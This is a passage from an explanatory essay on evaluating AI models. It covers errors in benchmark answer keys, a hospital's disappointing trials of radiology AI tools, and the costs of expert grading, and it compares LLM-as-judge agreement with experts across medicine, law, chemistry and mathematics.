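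The effect on close reading is harder to estimate. A year before the correction, Ho and colleagues counted 16 of o3-mini-high's 29 attempts at FrontierMath as failures. Some of those answers may have been right, or the problem may have had no right answer. In either case, a mathematician would have been looking for a mistake that the model hadn't made.

Outside reviewers found many of these errors, but such review depends on access to the questions and solutions. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because most of its questions are public and contributors had to supply a detailed solution with each one. Outsiders could not have audited FrontierMath this way, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of its problems to keep the rest out of models' training data. Benchmark developers could keep their questions secret and still have independent mathematicians check them before anyone reports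 a score.

### High scores that disappointed a hospital

Expert labels can also be a poor standard even when the experts are careful. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study at a large American hospital whose radiology managers were evaluating five AI tools. The developers reported high accuracy, including an AUC of 0.989 for a tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The managers, themselves radiologists, then tried the tools on their own hospital's cases and compared the results mostly with the opinions of one or two colleagues. None of the tools met expectations, and the one for outlining brain tumours included half the scalp.

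When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the labels recorded experts' conclusions but not how experts reach them. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing the X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas. Hospitals use different atlases and methods, so a tool that is right by one hospital's standard can be wrong by another's. The ultrasound tool received only two cropped images, while a radiologist would also consider the patient's clinical details.

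The mammogram tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. But the radiologists in the developers' study had not seen the patients' earlier images, a restriction meant to make the comparison fair. Lebovitz and colleagues write that reading a mammogram without them in practice would count as malpractice. They present the missing images as a flaw in the labels, although their own table lists biopsies as the source of the labels. The missing images probably put the radiologists at a disadvantage, which would have made the tool's advantage look larger than it was.

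The study is good evidence that a high score against expert labels may not carry over to another hospital, but weaker evidence that the missing know-how caused the poor results. It gives no scores for the hospital's own trials, and differences in patients or equipment could also have been the cause. The managers also came to doubt the labels they had used in those trials, because their colleagues often disagreed with each other.

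The patient's later outcome is a better standard. For breast cancer, that means a biopsy or long-term follow-up, which the managers considered more reliable than an opinion, though it takes time and money. Bone age has no such test. The hospital still went ahead with three of the five tools, including one that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. A radiologist would read every image anyway, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms.

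### Expectations and fluent writing

Judges who expect a model to fail may read its answers less generously, and those who admire it may overlook gaps. The usual remedy is blinding, which means not telling judges whose work they are assessing. CheckMate, First Proof and the skin-cancer study all did this with little effort, but none had an unblinded group for comparison, so they don't show how much blinding changed the verdicts.

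First Proof's referees also knew that every solution came from an AI system. The organisers could test whether this affects the referees' judgements, because each contributor supplies a private human proof. They could give that proof an animal name, like those given to the AI solutions, and send it to referees who hadn't seen it. They could then compare how often referees claim to find errors in correct human proofs and in correct AI ones.

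Fluent writing can also mislead experts, since people tend to take polish as a sign of care. It may partly explain why some of CheckMate's volunteers gave full marks to incorrect proofs, but the study didn't isolate its effect. To measure that effect, researchers could take proofs with known errors, write a polished and a rough version of each, and assign them to mathematicians at random.

First Proof scores correctness and exposition separately, which should help referees keep the two apart, though nobody has measured whether it does. There is more evidence for having experts publish their reasons and the material they judged, since this lets readers find the slips in Wenda Li's assessment of GPT-4.

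### When the model is better than the judge

Experts have most trouble judging a model whose knowledge exceeds their own. If such a model's answer contradicts an expert's, it is no longer safe to assume that the expert is right. In the FrontierMath review, for example, AI found errors that the mathematicians who vetted the problems had missed. The people who then checked these errors had an easier job than the vetters, since confirming a specific mistake usually takes less skill than finding it.

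Relying on models to point out mistakes in an answer key can leave the corrected scores somewhat too high. A review that concentrates on questions where models disagree with the key will find the errors that lowered the models' scores. It will tend to miss questions where the expert and the models made the same mistake, because those look like correct answers. Having experts also recheck a random sample of unflagged questions would give an estimate of how many such errors remain.

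## What does expert study cost, and can automated judges replace the experts?

Experts who recheck a benchmark's answers or read a model's work closely can cover only so many cases. Researchers therefore have to choose between studying a few cases in depth and grading many quickly. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error shows how much precision they lose with a small sample:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

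Here p is the model's success rate and n is the number of cases. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, at about 18 percentage points for 30 cases and about 3 points for 1,000. If a model succeeds in 15 of 30 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%.

A small sample is much better at revealing that a fault exists. If an error occurs in 10% of a model's answers, 30 random answers have a 96% chance of including at least one example. For an error in 1% of answers, the chance is 26%. A thousand answers would almost certainly include both kinds of error, but someone who only marked them right or wrong would not learn that either exists. For example, a count of First Proof's correct solutions would not have revealed the uncredited borrowing from Schwartz's paper.

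Large samples can also be less precise than they look. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, from nursing to law. For each model, experts made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. But verdicts on the same task tend to be similar. If all nine were always identical, the margin would be nearly 7 points.

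### What expert time costs

In each GDPval comparison, an expert ranked unlabelled pieces of work, such as a model's spreadsheet and a human professional's. This took more than an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model amount to about a year of full-time work. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86, using median wages for the occupation. At that price, the comparisons would cost about $170,000. Later reviews of the same task were probably faster, but Patwardhan and colleagues say that median wages probably understate what such experienced people charge.

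Grading proofs takes a similar amount of time. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 evaluators grade five models' proofs of 272 university-level problems. The evaluators' training ranged from doctoral courses to completed doctorates, and each graded problems in their own area. They spent more than 1,000 hours on 1,360 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof, and that time was often split between two evaluators.

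Smaller studies can be cheap. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) paid 20 dietitians and psychologists $75 each, or $1,500 in total. But they compared only two models in two fields, and they attribute both limits to the cost of expert judgements.

Models also change while experts are grading. Gonzalez and colleagues chose the latest models available when their evaluation began, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out before they published. GPT-5.2 Pro attempted First Proof's first batch in February 2026, and by the third batch in October the OpenAI model was GPT-6 Astra. An expert study that takes eight months will often describe a model that many people no longer use.

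### When judges and experts disagreed

An automated judge can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to read a few, but it may not give the same verdicts.

An early test of automated judges against experts had discouraging results. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a program that lets GPT-4 use 18 tools for tasks such as planning a synthesis. The researchers gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without the tools. Four chemists rated the answers to every task, as did a language model called EvaluatorGPT.

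The chemists preferred ChemCrow because its chemistry was more accurate and it completed more of each task. EvaluatorGPT gave higher scores to plain GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and seemed more complete but contained invented facts. The chemists favoured GPT-4 only on easier tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could use what it had memorised.

Bran and colleagues conclude that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also can't judge the answers. That is plausible, but EvaluatorGPT's instructions may also have contributed to its disagreement with the chemists. The chemists rated the correctness of the chemistry separately, while EvaluatorGPT graded only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was right. A judge told to check each chemical claim, and given tools to do so, might have come closer to the chemists' ratings.

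Szymanski and colleagues wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answers in dietetics, and ten clinical psychologists did so in mental health. GPT-4, the automated judge, chose in both fields. The researchers later asked people with no special training to choose as well. The table shows how often the different judges chose the same answer.

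| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was not far above chance. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by only 4 percentage points.

In the written explanations, one psychologist objected to an answer that told a person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful advice of this kind. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information would overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that language models have learned lay people's preferences, because developers mostly train them on lay people's ratings. The 80%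 agreement fits this explanation, but a direct test would have to compare judges trained on different people's ratings.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, came closer to the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't assess reliably because, for example, they needed internet access or a programming language it couldn't run.

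The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that language models favour their own answers. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

### Judges that match experts

Several studies from 2026 report better results. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges on five kinds of clinical case. The table compares the best model for each kind of case with the physicians. NEJM stands for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

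| Cases | Best judge | Agreement with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Hospital emergency room | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Management decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five. But the table shows the judge that did best on each, which a hospital could not know in advance for a new kind of case. No model matched the physicians on all five, and choosing the wrong one could have serious consequences. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time.

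Some of the most impressive results rely on an uneven comparison. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers to questions about patients' records and agreed with the majority of three physicians on 76 of 79, more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But a majority verdict is steadier than one physician's, so any competent judge will agree with it more often than with a single physician. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) has a similar problem. Its best automated graders matched or slightly exceeded the agreement between two human markers, but the study compared them with the grades the markers settled on after resolving their differences.

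*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing both a group of language models and a second human panel with the original expert panels. The models' scores were closer to the original scores than the second panel's were. This is good evidence that automated judges can replace a second opinion on some tasks, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases while the models scored 300.

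*PatientAgentBench* (2026) also found that its automated judges agreed with individual clinicians at least as well as clinicians agreed with each other. On triage, the judges scored within one point of a clinician 84% of the time, while two clinicians scored within one point of each other 70% of the time. However, a one-point tolerance is generous, and the judges agreed with clinicians least on clinical safety.

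### What a judge can and can't take over

Automated judges work best when answers are easy to check. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* introduces ChemBench, which automatically scores models on more than 2,700 chemistry questions with known answers. Chemists have to write and check such questions, but they don't have to grade each new model. Automated judges also work well on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to find where a diagnosis appeared in a list and whether a clinician's argument had changed a model's conclusion. A clinician's audit found that these judges had precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96.

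*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that how closely automated judges match people depends on what they are asked to judge. Five models and three people rated the same items on different criteria. On a criterion they could verify, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

Written criteria make judgement easier to automate because experts have already decided what to assess. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that an automated judge working from detailed legal criteria agreed with lawyers on 79% of individual items (kappa 0.589). HealthBench's automated judge also used criteria that physicians had written.

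But experts can't write down every standard they use. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 exam answers. The examiners and models agreed where the rules prescribed how to mark. Where the rules were silent, the examiners divided between two coherent interpretations, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the one held by two of the three examiners. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees most with the panel will therefore build in that interpretation, and the results will no longer reflect the third examiner's.

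A judge can also have the same weaknesses as the model it grades. Four of the seven judges in Gonzalez and colleagues' study gave significantly higher marks than the human experts. Claude Opus 4.5's marks were too high by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick's by up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The judges sometimes rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic, the same fault that referees had complained about in First Proof's solutions.

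*BenGER* (2026) compares human and machine answers to problems in German law. With one expert's marks as the standard, the automated judge passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on human-written answers, but failed it on answers by language models. The study had too few reviewers to settle the question, but the failure is a serious concern because evaluations of models consist entirely of model-written answers.

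An automated judge has difficulty recognizing a new type of error that its instructions don't mention, and it can miss even predefined types. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, human experts found two main types of error in problems about connectivity, while the automated judge reported only one of them. Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference for GPT-5's proofs, which the judge scored at 82% and the experts at 81%. For the other models, the judge's and experts' overall scores diverged too.

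Adding judges doesn't reliably help, because they can all make the same mistake. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four automated judges assessed whether medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, though the difference from the more lenient clinician was less clear. Greater agreement among judges also doesn't necessarily mean better grading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a language model rewrote the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of summaries, this made the judges agree more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change.

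### Dividing the work

Many evaluations now combine experts with automated judges. Experts may write the criteria and leave the grading to a judge, or correct criteria that a model has drafted, as in QEDBENCH. They may also audit a random sample of a judge's verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues propose using judges to eliminate the worst models first, so experts only have to compare the best ones.

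Having experts write grading criteria saves the most time when many models will be given the same test, because the experts do the work only once. The time saved by an audit depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. Experts grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and find that the judge passed 12 answers it should have failed and failed 2 it should have passed. The judge's pass rate was therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected success rate is 60%.

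The margin on this estimate is about 7 points, versus about 10 from the 100 expert grades alone. Without the judge, experts would need to grade about 170 answers for the same precision. The judge saves them about 70 answers, or roughly 50 hours at QEDBENCH's 45 minutes per proof. If the judge had made only 3 generous mistakes and 1 harsh one, the same audit would be as precise as about 400 expert grades alone and would save around 225 hours.

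The judge itself may add little to the cost. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges agreed with human pass-or-fail grades as well as leading models did, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring every judge on a panel to approve a proof let fewer bad proofs through than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones. Researchers could send experts only the proofs on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to check for errors that all the judges share.

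An audit of an automated judge is useful only if it includes the errors the judge needs to catch. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports on rare diseases, justified its use of automated judges by comparing a judge's assessments with a clinician's on 30 reports. Their factuality scores were within two points of each other on 23 reports. On hallucination, both passed all 30, which the paper reports as perfect agreement. But neither identified any hallucinations, so the audit could not show whether the judge would detect one.

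A judge may also be more reliable on some criteria than on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper therefore recommends checking a judge on each criterion separately, since one that recognises missing facts may still misjudge whether a treatment is safe. Separate checks make the audit more expensive, but an average across criteria could hide a failure on the most important one.

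### Too narrow or too slow?

One objection to automated grading is that it measures only what someone already knew to ask about, and this is largely true of judges that work from fixed criteria. In GDPval, for example, the main score records only whether an expert preferred the model's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. The main score had counted these failures the same as losses over a slide's appearance. Once the researchers had defined the category, an automated judge could have looked for more cases of it.

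The objection is weaker against judges given open questions. Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, and it mostly repeated details from the question and the answers, while the experts drew on their own knowledge. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the more recent AI review of FrontierMath found errors that expert mathematicians had missed. A fair test would be to give experts and a current model the same 30 answers with no criteria, have other experts check the faults each side reports, and count the real faults that only one side found.

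Expert study is too slow and too small to measure progress during development. A developer can't spend a year of expert time on every version of a model, and 30 cases are too few to distinguish a version that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. An automated judge with a known bias may be good enough for that comparison if the bias is about the same for both versions.

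Finding out what to fix can take much less expert work. GDPval's experts had to explain their choices, and their explanations showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 points. Finding the squares didn't require all 1,980 comparisons, since an expert who opened five of GPT-5's original PDFs at random would have had about a 97% chance of seeing them.
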